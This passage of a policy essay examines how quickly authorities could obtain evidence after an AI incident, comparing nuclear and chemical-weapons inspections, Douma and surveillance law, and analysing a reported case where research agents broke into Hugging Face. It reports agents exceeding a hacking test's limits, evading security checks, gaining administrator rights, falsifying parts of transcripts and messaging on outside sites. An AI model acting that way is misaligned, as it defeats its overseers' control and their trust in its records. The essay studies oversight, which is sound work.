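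Access within 24 hours depends on the state's cooperation. In January 2020 the IAEA asked Iran, which was then applying the protocol provisionally, for access to two places where it suspected past nuclear activity. Iran refused. The agency could not force entry, and its inspectors reached the sites only in August and September, after its Board of Governors had criticised Iran and its director general had negotiated a deal in Tehran.

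The Chemical Weapons Convention, as published by the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), lets any member state request a "challenge inspection" of any location in another member state. The OPCW's Executive Council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of all its members vote to do so within 12 hours. Neither the requesting state nor the state to be inspected can take part in that decision, and the Council's deliberations may not delay the inspection.

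The inspected state still has considerable time to prepare. According to the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, the state receives at least 12 hours' notice of the team's arrival in the country. It must bring the inspectors to the site within 36 hours of that arrival, and the two sides can then negotiate the site's boundary for up to 72 hours. Access inside must begin no later than 108 hours after arrival. A team that arrives 12 hours after the notice could therefore enter as late as five days after the notice.

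Two rules make it harder to remove or hide evidence. Within 12 hours of the team's arrival, the state must start recording every vehicle that leaves the site. It may protect secrets through "managed access", for example by covering equipment or limiting what a sample test can detect, but it must make every reasonable effort to address the inspectors' concern in another way. No state is publicly recorded as having requested a challenge inspection since the convention took effect in 1997, so nobody knows whether states would keep to the timetable.

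### The delay at Douma

On 7 April 2018, reports spread of a chemical attack on Douma, a town near Damascus that rebels had held. The attack reportedly killed between 40 and 70 people. Opposition groups blamed the Syrian government, which denied the attack and accused rebels of fabricating it. OPCW inspectors first reached one of the sites 14 days later.

| Day | Date | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 April 2018 | Alleged attack |
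| 2 | 9 April | OPCW mobilises nine inspectors and two interpreters |
| 3 | 10 April | OPCW and Syria exchange letters about sending the team |
| 7 | 14 April | Inspectors arrive in Damascus; the full team is there a day later |
| 9 | 16 April | Parties formally agree on armed escorts |
| 10 or 11 | 17 or 18 April | UN security staff come under fire while checking two sites |
| 14 | 21 April | Inspectors visit the first site |
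| 18 | 25 April | Inspectors visit a second site |
| 45 | 22 May | First laboratory results |
| 328 | 1 March 2019 | Final report |

The team belonged to a fact-finding mission that had held a standing mandate since 2014, and it entered with Syria's agreement, not under the challenge procedure. The OPCW's interim report (2018) attributes the wait in Damascus to security. Syrian and Russian representatives warned of mines, explosives and hidden fighters, and the UN's security representative agreed. Syria would guarantee the team's safety only if Russian military police also took part. When UN staff went to check the sites, they met a hostile crowd at one, and at the other they came under gunfire and someone threw a grenade. The incident reportedly killed two people and injured a Russian soldier.

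The interim report dates that visit to 18 April, but an OPCW update issued on 18 April says it happened "yesterday", so 17 April is more likely.

The danger explains only half the delay. The inspectors needed a week to get to Damascus, so they would have arrived at least seven days after the event even if the site had been safe. The parties that controlled the road into Douma also had a stake in the findings. The American ambassador to the OPCW suggested that Russia might have tampered with the site, which Russia denied. At one building, Syrian representatives didn't open some locked apartments, saying they had no authority to force entry.

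The United States, Britain and France fired missiles at Syrian targets a few hours before the inspectors reached Damascus, according to TASS, Russia's state news agency. The final report found "reasonable grounds" to believe that chlorine had been used as a weapon, according to the Inquirer's *Chemical weapons watchdog says chlorine was used in Douma attack* (2019). The mission's mandate didn't include naming a culprit, but in January 2023 a separate OPCW team concluded that the Syrian air force had carried out the attack.

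### Which features make access fast, and does AI have them?

The faster regimes share five features: standing authority, staff already in place, records built to survive, an automatic duty to preserve them, and a duty on the company to help investigators read them. A short deadline matters less than any of these. The air-accident statute sets no deadline in hours, while Iran delayed for months an inspection requested with 24 hours' notice. The e-Evidence Regulation gives service providers eight hours to produce digital evidence in an emergency, but that period starts only after someone has identified the provider and issued an order.

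Standing authority removes most of the time needed to issue an order. The AI Office has only partial standing authority, since it must consult the member states' Board and adopt a decision before it can compel access to a model. No American agency has an equivalent power designed for AI. A law could authorise named officials to read a developer's incident logs as soon as a listed event occurs. Legislators would find it harder to list such events for AI than for aircraft, because it is easier to dispute whether an AI incident has occurred than whether a plane has crashed.

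A resident inspector at OpenAI with an employee's access could have begun reading the Hugging Face transcripts by the day OpenAI announced its role, 30 days before Alabama's subpoena. The staffing is manageable, since the NRC covers more than 50 sites and only a handful of companies train frontier models. Some AI companies have promised to host outside evaluators, but invited evaluators lack a resident inspector's legal right to stay. Inspectors who work beside the same people for years may become too sympathetic to them, so the NRC limits a posting to seven years. Resident inspectors would also help little if a small business had built the agent and run it on rented servers.

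AI has nothing like a compulsory flight recorder. An equivalent would write each prompt, tool call and reply to storage the agent can't alter, in a format investigators can already read. Storage isn't much of an obstacle for a developer's own agents. If 1,000 agents each produced 100 tokens (word fragments of about four bytes) every second, their text would fill about 35 gigabytes a day, or under 13 terabytes a year. Web pages, images and files that the agents read would add more.

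Customers' conversations are harder to preserve because many businesses choose zero data retention to protect secrets. Pilots had a similar concern about cockpit recordings, so Congress barred the National Transportation Safety Board from releasing the audio to the public, though it can publish relevant parts of a transcript. Strict limits on use could make customers more willing to accept a recorder for high-risk agents, but they would still have to trust the developer to store the data securely.

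An automatic duty to preserve records is the easiest feature to adopt. It would begin with the incident, as it does for aircraft, so records wouldn't disappear while officials looked for the right legal power. It would also disrupt a developer less than an airline, which can't fly a damaged aircraft while investigators hold it. A developer can set aside a checkpoint and a copy of the logs and keep its service running. The duty needs a clear starting point, however, because a company that hasn't noticed an incident won't stop deleting records.

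METR's transcripts from the Hugging Face break-in lacked timestamps for individual actions, so help with reading the evidence would have been useful. An American subpoena for documents wouldn't oblige a company's engineers to explain a log format the same night. An AI law could copy wording from the 2024 amendment for air accidents and from the duties on staff during competition inspections.

### Where the comparison breaks

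Model weights can be copied and taken off a site without anything appearing to be missing, unlike wreckage. Exit monitoring at a chemical site covers vehicles, but the treaty doesn't let inspectors search people leaving the site or their personal cars. An employee could carry a one-terabyte model past them on a pocket-sized drive. Someone could also send the same file over a fast network connection in minutes, long before the state's 12-hour deadline to begin its own monitoring. An equivalent for AI would have to record outgoing network traffic continuously, starting before any inspection, and would still reveal only copies made while it was running.

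Managed access also works less well for AI incidents. Inspectors may still be able to test for a nerve agent when a machine is covered to protect a trade secret. The treaty also lets a site log off its computer systems, but in an AI incident the evidence is on those systems. A developer would need other protections, such as hiding unrelated customers' data while investigators search the logs on its premises.

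A model can also change between the incident and the inspection. Further training may alter its behaviour within hours, and a new system prompt can do so immediately, with no outward sign of either. An air-accident investigator can identify an engine by its serial number. The closest equivalent for a model is a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the file that changes if even one weight does. If developers had to file the hash of each model version with a regulator before using it, inspectors could check that they had received the right weights. Developers would need to file separate hashes for inspectors to check the prompt, tools and agent software as well.

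Most inspection laws also apply to a particular place, such as the property where an accident happened, a nuclear site or the area inside an agreed boundary. An AI agent may run on servers in three countries, use a model hosted in a fourth and attack a victim in a fifth. Competition inspectors partly avoid this problem by searching whatever cloud accounts a company's staff can open. Inspectors of AI developers could do the same from a developer's office if the office was in their jurisdiction and its staff had the necessary permissions. A European sales office, for example, might have no access to the logs of agents that an American research team runs.

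In the benefits case, the judge must first decide whether there was an AI attack at all. Her position is closer to Douma than to any air crash, because at Douma interested parties disputed what had happened and controlled access to the evidence. A challenge inspection suits such a dispute better than a procedure that can't begin until everyone agrees on what happened, because an accusation is enough to start one and only a large majority can stop it. Under an AI law, a government's claim of an AI emergency could likewise trigger independent access to both the developer's logs and the government's own network records.

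## Once an order is served, how soon can the evidence be used?

Copying the files is usually the quickest step. At two bytes per parameter, a model with one trillion parameters takes up 2 terabytes, which would transfer in about 27 minutes over a connection of 10 gigabits per second. Logs are much smaller. If an incident produced 1,300 transcripts averaging three million tokens each, at about four bytes per token, the text would take up about 16 gigabytes and transfer over the same connection in about 13 seconds. Most of the wait after an order therefore comes from finding the right files, getting the model to run and working out what the records mean.

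### What takes longer than copying

A developer may have many checkpoints of a model and several models derived from it. According to OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face incident, the company linked its agents to the break-in on 20 July and had locked down the weights of the model family by 23 July. On 29 July it found and shut down another checkpoint from the same family, which had been handling little traffic. OpenAI took nine days to find that checkpoint in its own systems, so an order for "the model" could easily produce the wrong version.

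Running the model also requires chips and software. Two terabytes of weights would fill 25 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, and processing text would take more memory. An authority with its own copy of the weights would need a cluster of this kind and the developer's code for running the model. For an unreleased prototype, that code may exist only inside the company. Examiners who use the developer's servers, as the Commission's access rules allow, don't have to obtain either.

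The software around a model can greatly affect how it behaves. After the incident, OpenAI measured how often a model tried to compromise infrastructure during the same hacking evaluation. The rate could fall more than 100-fold when the model ran with ChatGPT's production software and system prompt. An investigator who tested the weights through an ordinary chat interface might therefore wrongly conclude that the model was harmless. A faithful rerun would need the original evaluation, the package server that the agents misused and enough agents to influence one another. OpenAI has since removed that server from its research environment, so investigators would have to rebuild it.

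Lawyers add time when they check material for customer data, legal advice and trade secrets. At OpenAI, the three reviewers from METR and Redwood Research read unredacted transcripts, and the company proposed redactions only to their report. That still took a week, from METR's last major revision on 19 August to publication on 26 August. An authority could also let investigators read the material first and settle the redactions before it published anything, so that the lawyers' checks wouldn't delay an urgent answer to a judge.

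Government security clearance can take weeks or months, so investigators need it before an incident. Companies can also prepare. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had given six METR employees company hardware, office space and access broadly comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. The arrangement is voluntary, but people with such access could start reading on the first night, much as a resident inspector could.

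### Reading billions of tokens

According to METR, the Hugging Face transcripts are often many millions of tokens long. If they average three million tokens, 1,300 transcripts contain 3.9 billion, and one person reading 250 words a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need almost a century to read them all. The reviewers therefore used AI agents to search the transcripts for 12 kinds of behaviour, such as evading security checks or trying to alert humans.

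OpenAI first let the reviewers process 40 million tokens a minute and later raised the limit to 400 million. Twelve passes through 3.9 billion tokens would take almost 20 hours at the lower rate and about two hours at the higher one. The reviewers used roughly $400,000 of computing credits, which OpenAI provided free. An authority would need its own budget or a legal right to use the developer's capacity.

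It would also need a model whose safety filters don't block the work. Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack on its systems with commercial models, but their filters blocked the requests because the logs contained real attack commands. It then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download), and ran it on its own machines. This let its staff do in hours what would usually take days, and kept the stolen credentials in the logs from leaving the company. METR had similar trouble with filters until OpenAI gave it a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without them.

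GPT-5.6 Sol was a poor choice for an independent inquiry because it had also powered some of the attacking agents. METR found no specific case of it lying in the analysis but couldn't rule this out. The analysis agents also made ordinary mistakes. One missed a large amount of data while making an early chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. A court should want the analysis done by a model from a different developer, and a person should read every passage that a finding depends on.

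### What six days at OpenAI established

The METR and Redwood review provides the best available measurement of how long this work takes, although the access was voluntary and supervised. The reviewers spent three two-day periods on OpenAI's premises and interviewed nine of its researchers in some depth.

| Visit | Transcripts available | State of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80, rising to 285 | Too uncertain for confident conclusions |
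| 5–6 August | About 285 | A better picture of the agents' reasoning, but only about 30% of the relevant activity |
| 15–16 August | About 1,300 | A nearly complete set, with just over 90% of the activity on the agents' main message board |

The improvement in August came mainly from choosing transcripts differently. OpenAI had assembled the earlier set by searching for signs of particular steps in the intrusion. For the last visit, it supplied every transcript that mentioned the message board and came from the relevant evaluation and dates. An authority should likewise demand all runs that contacted a named server between two dates, because a request for "relevant" transcripts lets the company decide which ones to supply.

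METR also tested whether the set was complete by taking 100 random messages from the board and looking for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. On the second visit, 15 of the messages concerned the Hugging Face attack, and the reviewers could trace only three of them. OpenAI later found six with a more detailed search. On the third visit, the reviewers repeated the test with a new sample and traced 93 of the 100 messages to the exact action that produced them. The test relied on the board being a separate record of the same events, so an investigator with only the developer's transcripts could not run it.

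The reviewers concluded from this material that about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. About 95 per cent of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. All or nearly all had started with a hacking test whose instructions restricted them to one specified flaw in the target. Although many agents also took assignments from other agents, this is good evidence that no person ordered the break-in, which is one of the facts the judge in the benefits case needs.

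The transcripts also changed the explanation of the agents' motive. In the account that Schneier quotes, Hugging Face inferred that the agents wanted to steal the test's solutions. The reviewers, who could read the agents' written reasoning, concluded that they mainly wanted to find out how the automated scorer worked. Written reasoning isn't always reliable, but without it the reviewers would have had to infer the motive from the agents' actions, as Hugging Face did.

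### What the review could not settle

OpenAI and the reviewers agreed on seven questions, including which models took part, what instructions they had and whether they hid their actions. OpenAI set the review period as 26 June to 13 July, but almost all the transcripts dated from 7 July or later. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives the period as 7 to 13 July. The review did not cover earlier unauthorised message boards, the later break-in to OpenAI's own systems, attacks on unrelated targets, the quality of the safeguards or the quality of OpenAI's own investigation.

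MeriTalk (2026) points out that the review therefore didn't determine when OpenAI learned of the agents' behaviour, which could decide who is liable. The only detailed public account comes from OpenAI, which reports that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June. Staff traced the activity to the hacking evaluation and its message board, but the on-call team advised them that they didn't need to stop the run. To check this account, an authority would need the staff's messages and the original alert as well as the agents' transcripts.

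The reviewers couldn't query the main model, which OpenAI had shut down, or search the company's infrastructure themselves. They could examine what its agents had done in July, but couldn't test whether the model would do the same with different instructions. Senator Hawley complained that the auditors had "limited visibility" into the events before and after the attack (Kapko, 2026, *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*). OpenAI replied that it had investigated extensively and published a detailed report.

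A reviewer's wish to be invited back can also influence a voluntary review. METR acknowledges that its work depends on good relations with developers, and that concern about discouraging future invitations affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions, though it stands by its conclusions. An official with a legal right of access would have less reason for this concern.

### If an agent may have changed the records

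METR found that agents had falsified parts of roughly 7 per cent of the transcripts, always on a small scale. It found no sign that any agent had rewritten earlier entries, but couldn't rule it out. The records are still useful, but investigators can't assume a log is reliable just because it came from the developer's own systems.

**Independent copies** that the agent can't reach are the best protection. METR read transcripts produced by a separate logging system, so they were unaffected when agents edited the log files they could reach. The timing of a copy also matters. OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, after agents had gained administrator rights over the system that hosted it. METR thinks it unlikely that the agents materially altered the messages, but an earlier copy would have removed most of the doubt.

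Stopping an attack can destroy evidence too. In its first response, OpenAI wiped and reinstalled machines it knew the agents had compromised, and began rebuilding the whole cluster. Hugging Face also rebuilt its affected machines. Both had good reason to remove the intruder quickly, but wiping a disk erases evidence of what the intruder did. An order could require engineers to copy each disk before wiping it, unless copying would prolong the attack.

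**Records held by third parties** let investigators check one company's version of events against another's. On 20 July OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files saved from an outside account its agents had used. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials after its own break-in. During its investigation, it had also seen the same outside account and the address of an OpenAI server. The companies could therefore connect the two incidents without either having to trust the other's logs.

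Outside records can also reveal events that official investigators never looked for. Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) cites researchers who found nearly 20,000 posts on an abandoned German website. The agents that wrote them identified themselves as OpenAI's and had used the site for weeks to communicate. An agent can give a false identity, so an investigator would still have to match the posts to transcripts or network records.

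A **cryptographic hash** is a fixed fingerprint that shows whether a file has changed since a known time. It could identify a model version, and it works for logs as well. Software that reads one gigabyte per second can hash a 2-terabyte file in about 33 minutes. The company should then deposit the hash with a court or regulator, because anyone able to alter both the file and its stored hash could conceal the change. A hash doesn't show that the contents were true to begin with, so it wouldn't reveal an entry that an agent had falsified before the file was hashed.

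### Three forms of access

An authority can ask the company questions, use the evidence under supervision on the company's premises, or take a full copy. The times below are estimates that assume the company cooperates and the authority has already prepared.

| Form | First useful result | What it can establish | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions answered by the company | Hours for a simple fact; weeks for a disputed one | Which accounts, models and staff were involved, and the company's explanation | The company chooses and interprets the evidence |
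| Supervised use on its premises | About a day for a provisional answer; a week or more for a tested one | What the logs contain, and how the model behaves if it still runs | The company can limit the data or watch the tests |
| Full copy held by the authority | Hours for logs; days or weeks for weights | The same, with repeated and private tests | A leak could be disastrous, and missing data stay missing |

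Questions work well when the answer is easy to check, such as whether a network address belongs to the company, but badly when the authority needs the underlying records. Representative Casar's office (2026) complained that OpenAI, in its reply of 31 August, referred to a presentation, a blog post, technical reports and the outside review, but did not release the logs he had asked for.

A review based only on the company's documents has the same weakness. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of its report, and Anthropic could veto publication. Anthropic made no redactions and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions, but they had no underlying data to check the company's statements against.

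More access usually means more work. Anthropic shared extensive non-public data for METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), as part of a wider study of how AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. That study took 11 weeks, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* An incident inquiry with one urgent question could be much shorter, because the study examined a broad trend.

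Supervised findings can also be hard for outsiders to verify. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the company's heavy redactions to the study made METR's work harder to check. He argued that publishing the details would help others speed up their development. A judge could avoid this trade-off by reading the full evidence in private.

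For most emergencies, the best combination is a full copy of the incident's logs and supervised testing of the model. The logs are small and answer most of the immediate questions, and the copy remains available if the developer later stops cooperating. It still needs secure storage, since it may contain stolen passwords and customers' data. A copy of the weights adds little on the first night and creates a much greater risk, so it can wait unless the developer obstructs the tests.

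### After 6 hours, 24 hours and 7 days

The following estimate starts when an authority serves its order, so it excludes the time spent on detection, notice and issuing the order. It assumes that the authority has identified the right developer, the logs still exist and the company has engineers on call. It also assumes that the investigators already have clearance, computing capacity and a tested model for analysis, and that the incident is no larger than the Hugging Face attack. If any of these assumptions is wrong, the work could take days longer.

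| Time after service | What investigators could probably know | What would probably remain open |
|---|---|---|
| 6 hours | Whether accounts, addresses or credentials in the developer's records match the victim's; whether known agents are still running; what a few transcripts contain | How many agents took part; whether the records are complete |
| 24 hours | A rough timeline; whether a person ordered the attack, according to the transcripts found so far; results of simple tests if the model can run | The full motive; whether other models or developers were involved |
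| 7 days | A tested estimate of completeness; a detailed sequence of events; the approximate number of agents and their likely motive | Who at the company knew, and when; how training led to the behaviour; whether an agent hid its tampering well |

The 6-hour estimate is shorter than the time OpenAI took in July. A monitoring alert on 19 July led OpenAI to investigate, and the next day it connected its agents to the Hugging Face break-in. But investigators with both sets of records would know from the start what to compare. The 24-hour estimate is based on Hugging Face having analysed its logs in hours, but the METR and Redwood reviewers still had no confident conclusions after their first two days. Their six days on site were also spread over more than two weeks, so the 7-day estimate depends on the company supplying a nearly complete set of transcripts almost immediately.

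Investigators can confirm a developer's involvement much sooner than they can rule it out. If a credential from the benefits system appears in a developer's transcripts, the judge has a strong lead within hours. If the search finds nothing, the relevant transcript may not have been collected yet. The agent may also belong to another developer, or run on a downloaded model whose user kept no logs. On the first night, the judge could therefore seldom reject a false claim of an AI attack unless the benefits system's own records showed that nobody had broken in.

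## Who should authorise an urgent demand, and what would stop its misuse?

On the first night of the benefits case, the judge needs evidence to test the claim of an emergency, before anyone has shown that an AI agent attacked anything. A law that got her this evidence in time would have to allow demands based on unproven claims. Ministers could then use the same law to seize a developer's weights, its most valuable asset, by making a false claim of emergency.

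This argument assumes that nobody can test the claim without compelling the developer to produce evidence. That is mostly right, unless the benefits system's own records show that nobody broke in.

The argument also assumes that the people who make the claim control the power to compel access. If ministers have to persuade a judge, and an examiner who doesn't work for them reads the material, a false claim only leads to an investigation of that claim.

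The law can use separate powers for different kinds of evidence. It can give investigators quick access to logs but slower access to weights, since they seldom need a copy of the weights on the first night. A transfer of weights is also hard to reverse reliably, because officials who delete one copy can't prove that there isn't another.

The argument is therefore a good reason not to give the government a single emergency power over all the evidence, but it doesn't rule out giving narrower powers to other bodies. It also doesn't cover misuse by inaction. A government that has made up an attack has no reason to demand the transcript that would expose the lie, so if only ministers can start an emergency demand, they can protect the false claim by not demanding the evidence.

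### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In 2026, the US Defense Department and the frontier developer Anthropic disputed the terms on which the military could use Anthropic's model Claude, and the government used national-security powers against the company. Nobody is publicly known to have demanded the model's weights for an investigation, but the court records show what officials threatened, how good their evidence was and how long judges took to review it.

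In autumn 2025 the US Defense Department told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave him until 17:00 on 27 February to drop those too. Otherwise the department would label Anthropic a "supply chain risk", cutting it off from defence work, or might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

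The evidence for the second threat is strong. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) records it as undisputed, based on an Anthropic executive's account of the meeting. Two days after the meeting, Amodei (2026) described both threats in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* and called them contradictory, since one treated the company as a danger to national security and the other Claude as essential to it.

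Press reports differ on what officials would have used the Act for. Axios' *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards* (2026) describes a plan to make Anthropic adapt its model to the military's needs. According to Bloomberg's *US Warns Anthropic to Allow Unrestricted Use of AI by Military* (2026), officials threatened to use the software even if the company didn't agree.

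No order under the Act is publicly known to have followed, although Semafor's *Anthropic’s investors don’t have its back in its fight with the Pentagon* cited an unnamed person who said the president was still considering one. At 15:47 on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then barred military contractors from doing any business with the company, and his department formally designated it a supply chain risk on 3 March.

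In August, Judge Rita Lin of the California court ruled that these measures were unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's criticism of the government. The government's entire rationale was in a four-page memorandum written after the two announcements of 27 February. The government mainly feared that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation, but undisputed evidence showed that the company can't reach a model once the department has deployed it. Lin found that Anthropic could easily have corrected this misunderstanding if officials had given it notice and a chance to respond.

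On 25 September, however, the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation made under a different procurement law. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the majority found "ample support" for the department's fear that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse tasks the military considered authorised. The majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions, but held that a designation under this law did not require a bad motive on the company's part. The dissenting judge thought the law didn't cover a contractor that openly enforces its own restrictions.

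Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse expects the court to agree to a rehearing, because since 2018 it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

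The dispute is therefore not a settled example of bad faith, but it does give two reasons to be cautious about an emergency power over AI evidence. A loose definition of the danger can leave officials a lot of discretion, and ordinary litigation may come too late to protect a secret. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* dates Anthropic's emergency motion in Washington to 11 March and the court's refusal to 8 April. If officials had been holding a copy of the weights, four weeks would have been far too long to wait for a ruling. The Washington judges described the danger to Anthropic as a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company", although Lin's court did suspend the measures it was reviewing while the case continued.

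### Acting first and asking a judge afterwards

Some surveillance laws let officials act at once but require a judge to review the decision. The American Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) of 1978 normally requires a court order before the government monitors a suspected foreign agent's communications. The U.S. Code's *Issuance of order* lets the Attorney General authorise the surveillance first if an emergency leaves no time to get an order and the facts would justify one. The Attorney General must inform a judge at the time and apply for approval as soon as practicable, and within seven days.

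The UK's *Investigatory Powers Act 2016* has a similar procedure for intercepting communications and for "equipment interference", which includes hacking into a computer to copy its data. Normally a Judicial Commissioner (a serving or former senior judge) must approve the warrant before it takes effect. In an urgent case, the minister or other authorised official can issue it without this approval and then inform a Commissioner.

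| | FISA emergency authorisation | UK urgent warrant |
|---|---|---|
| Who acts first | Attorney General | Usually a minister; a senior police officer for some hacking warrants |
| Deadline | Application within 7 days; surveillance ends then without an order | Commissioner's decision by the end of the third working day after issue |
| If the judge refuses | Surveillance stops; strict limits on using or disclosing the material | Warrant lapses and activity stops; Commissioner can order destruction of the material |

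The British deadline is nominally shorter, but it is set in working days, so weekends lengthen it. If a minister issues a warrant at 18:00 on a Friday, the Commissioner has until the end of Wednesday, more than five days later. In 2020 ministers temporarily tripled the limit to nine working days because of the pandemic. An AI law should set the deadline in hours and let only a court extend it.

After a refusal, FISA bars the government from using or disclosing the material in any court, agency or legislative committee. Federal officials also can't use information about an American in any other way without that person's consent, unless it indicates a threat of death or serious injury and the Attorney General approves. The British rule is more flexible because the Commissioner can set conditions on keeping or using the material instead of ordering its destruction. However, a refusal doesn't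 make officials' earlier actions unlawful.

Copying FISA's rule into an AI law could help a dishonest government. Suppose an attorney general seizes transcripts, claiming that an agent is attacking the benefits system, and a judge then refuses approval because the evidence was too weak. The transcripts might prove that there was no attack, but the rule would keep them from the committee deciding on emergency powers. A better rule would stop the government from using the material against the company or its customers, but let the judge show the committee anything that contradicts the government's claim.

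An earlier American practice shows why automatic review is needed. Between 2003 and 2006 the FBI sent telephone companies more than 700 "exigent letters" requesting customers' call records immediately, often with a promise that a subpoena would follow. The Justice Department's inspector general later found that many of the requests did not involve an emergency and that the letters contained false statements about subpoenas. No judge had to approve the letters, so agents could keep using an emergency procedure for routine work.

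### A 72-hour freeze and an order for the weights

Suppose a duty official can order a developer to stop deleting the logs and checkpoints connected with the benefits system. The official must tell a judge immediately, and the order lapses after 72 hours unless the judge extends it. FISA has a precedent for the 72-hour limit. When a foreigner under surveillance enters the United States and a gap in monitoring would endanger life, an agency can keep monitoring them for up to 72 hours while it seeks emergency authority.

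If the claim is false, the harm is small. At the rate estimated earlier for 1,000 agents, the developer would have stored about 105 gigabytes of extra text. It would resume its normal deletion, and no official would have read anything. A freeze on every customer's data would be more intrusive, so the order should name the relevant accounts, models and dates. Officials also shouldn't be able to renew the order themselves, or they could turn a three-day freeze into permanent retention.

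If the same official could order delivery of the weights, and a judge reviewed the order within seven days, as under FISA, officials could make more than 370 copies in that time, at about 27 minutes for each 2-terabyte copy. Even one hidden copy would make a refusal by the judge ineffective. Excluding the copy from court would not help the developer either, because a model is valuable to anyone who can run it, whereas an intercepted phone call loses much of its value to the government if prosecutors can't use it.

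| | 72-hour freeze | Delivery of the weights |
|---|---|---|
| What the authority receives | Nothing | A working copy of the model |
| Cost of waiting a day | Logs may disappear for good | Small, if a freeze already protects the checkpoint |
| Harm if the claim was false | Extra storage; some private data kept for longer | Possible permanent loss of the secret |
| What a later refusal can undo | Almost everything | Official use, but not hidden copying |
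| Suitable approval | Duty official, with immediate notice to a judge | Judge in advance, after hearing the company |

By protecting the checkpoint, the freeze also removes most of the reason to hurry over the weights. The judge can spend a day hearing the developer without risking the evidence. An order to read transcripts should need more scrutiny than a freeze but less than an order for the weights. Officials can't forget what they have read, but a leak of one incident's transcripts would usually do less damage than a leak of the model. A judge could approve a transcript order by telephone the same night.

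Judge Lin's ruling in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California supports this distinction. As an example of when the government may act before a hearing, Lin cited freezing a suspected terrorist group's assets, because the money might otherwise disappear. Logs due for deletion present a similar risk, but weights under a freeze do not. Lin also held that a general appeal to national security can't justify skipping the hearing.

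The Washington appeals court was more forgiving. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* reports that Anthropic's petition quotes the majority as treating the missing procedure as harmless because it "would not have affected" Hegseth's decision. A law on AI evidence should therefore state that an order for weights is invalid without a prior hearing. Otherwise officials could argue afterwards that the company's objections would not have changed their decision.

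### Who should hold the power?

The table compares four possible holders in a case where a government may be making a false claim.

| Holder | Speed | Independence from that government | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive agency | Hours, with staff on call | Weak | Police and prosecutors |
| Independent regulator | Hours, if it has standing powers and night staff | Depends on who appoints, funds and can dismiss its leaders | Fines or licence conditions; usually a court for forced entry |
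| Court-appointed expert | Days, or hours from a list of approved people | Strong, if the courts are independent | The court's power to punish contempt |
| International body | Days or weeks | Strong towards one state, weaker towards powerful members | Mostly the cooperation of states |

An executive agency such as the FBI is the obvious choice when the emergency is real and the government's conduct isn't in question. It has investigators and secure computers, and can reach judges at night. But an agency that answers to the ministers making the claim has a reason to find evidence that supports them. A department that buys from the developer also has a commercial interest. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed Anthropic's designation, one of his under secretaries sent the company contract language with the message "we are very close here". His department shouldn't be able to demand Anthropic's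 secrets in an emergency.

A regulator can learn each developer's systems before anything goes wrong, as resident nuclear inspectors do with their plants. Its independence has to come from fixed terms, a protected budget and limits on dismissal, because a president or minister may otherwise be able to replace the head of an agency that is independent only in name. The EU AI Office is separate from the member states' governments, so it could check a claim by one of them with some credibility, but it is part of the Commission and would be a poor judge of an emergency the Commission declared.

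Experts appointed by a court can examine the evidence for the judge without working for either side, but they are difficult to find in time. American federal courts can appoint them only in a case that someone has already brought, and many candidates will have ties to a developer. Courts could keep a list of candidates who have security clearance and have declared their interests. Even then, the expert would need someone else to freeze the records and obtain access.

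An international inspectorate would be most useful if one state accused another's AI system of attacking it, or if the public trusted no institution in the country concerned. No such body has the power to inspect AI developers. It might also be too slow in an urgent case, since chemical weapons inspectors took 14 days to reach a site in Douma. It would be better suited to checking a national investigation afterwards.

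No single holder of the power does well on all three tests, so the safest arrangement divides the work. A regulator's duty officer could order the freeze, a judge could authorise access, and experts from the court's list could read the logs and report to the judge. The law should also let the court, or a minority of the legislature, start the process in case the government doesn't want its claim tested. One-third of a committee's members might be a reasonable threshold. These members might sometimes use the power to embarrass the government or a company, but they would need a judge's approval for anything beyond a freeze.

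This division slows a demand because several people have to be reached. A night rota and a standard form of order would cut the delay to perhaps an hour or two, which is short compared with the weeks that passed before the first binding demands about the Hugging Face attack.

### Objections about secrecy, security and privacy

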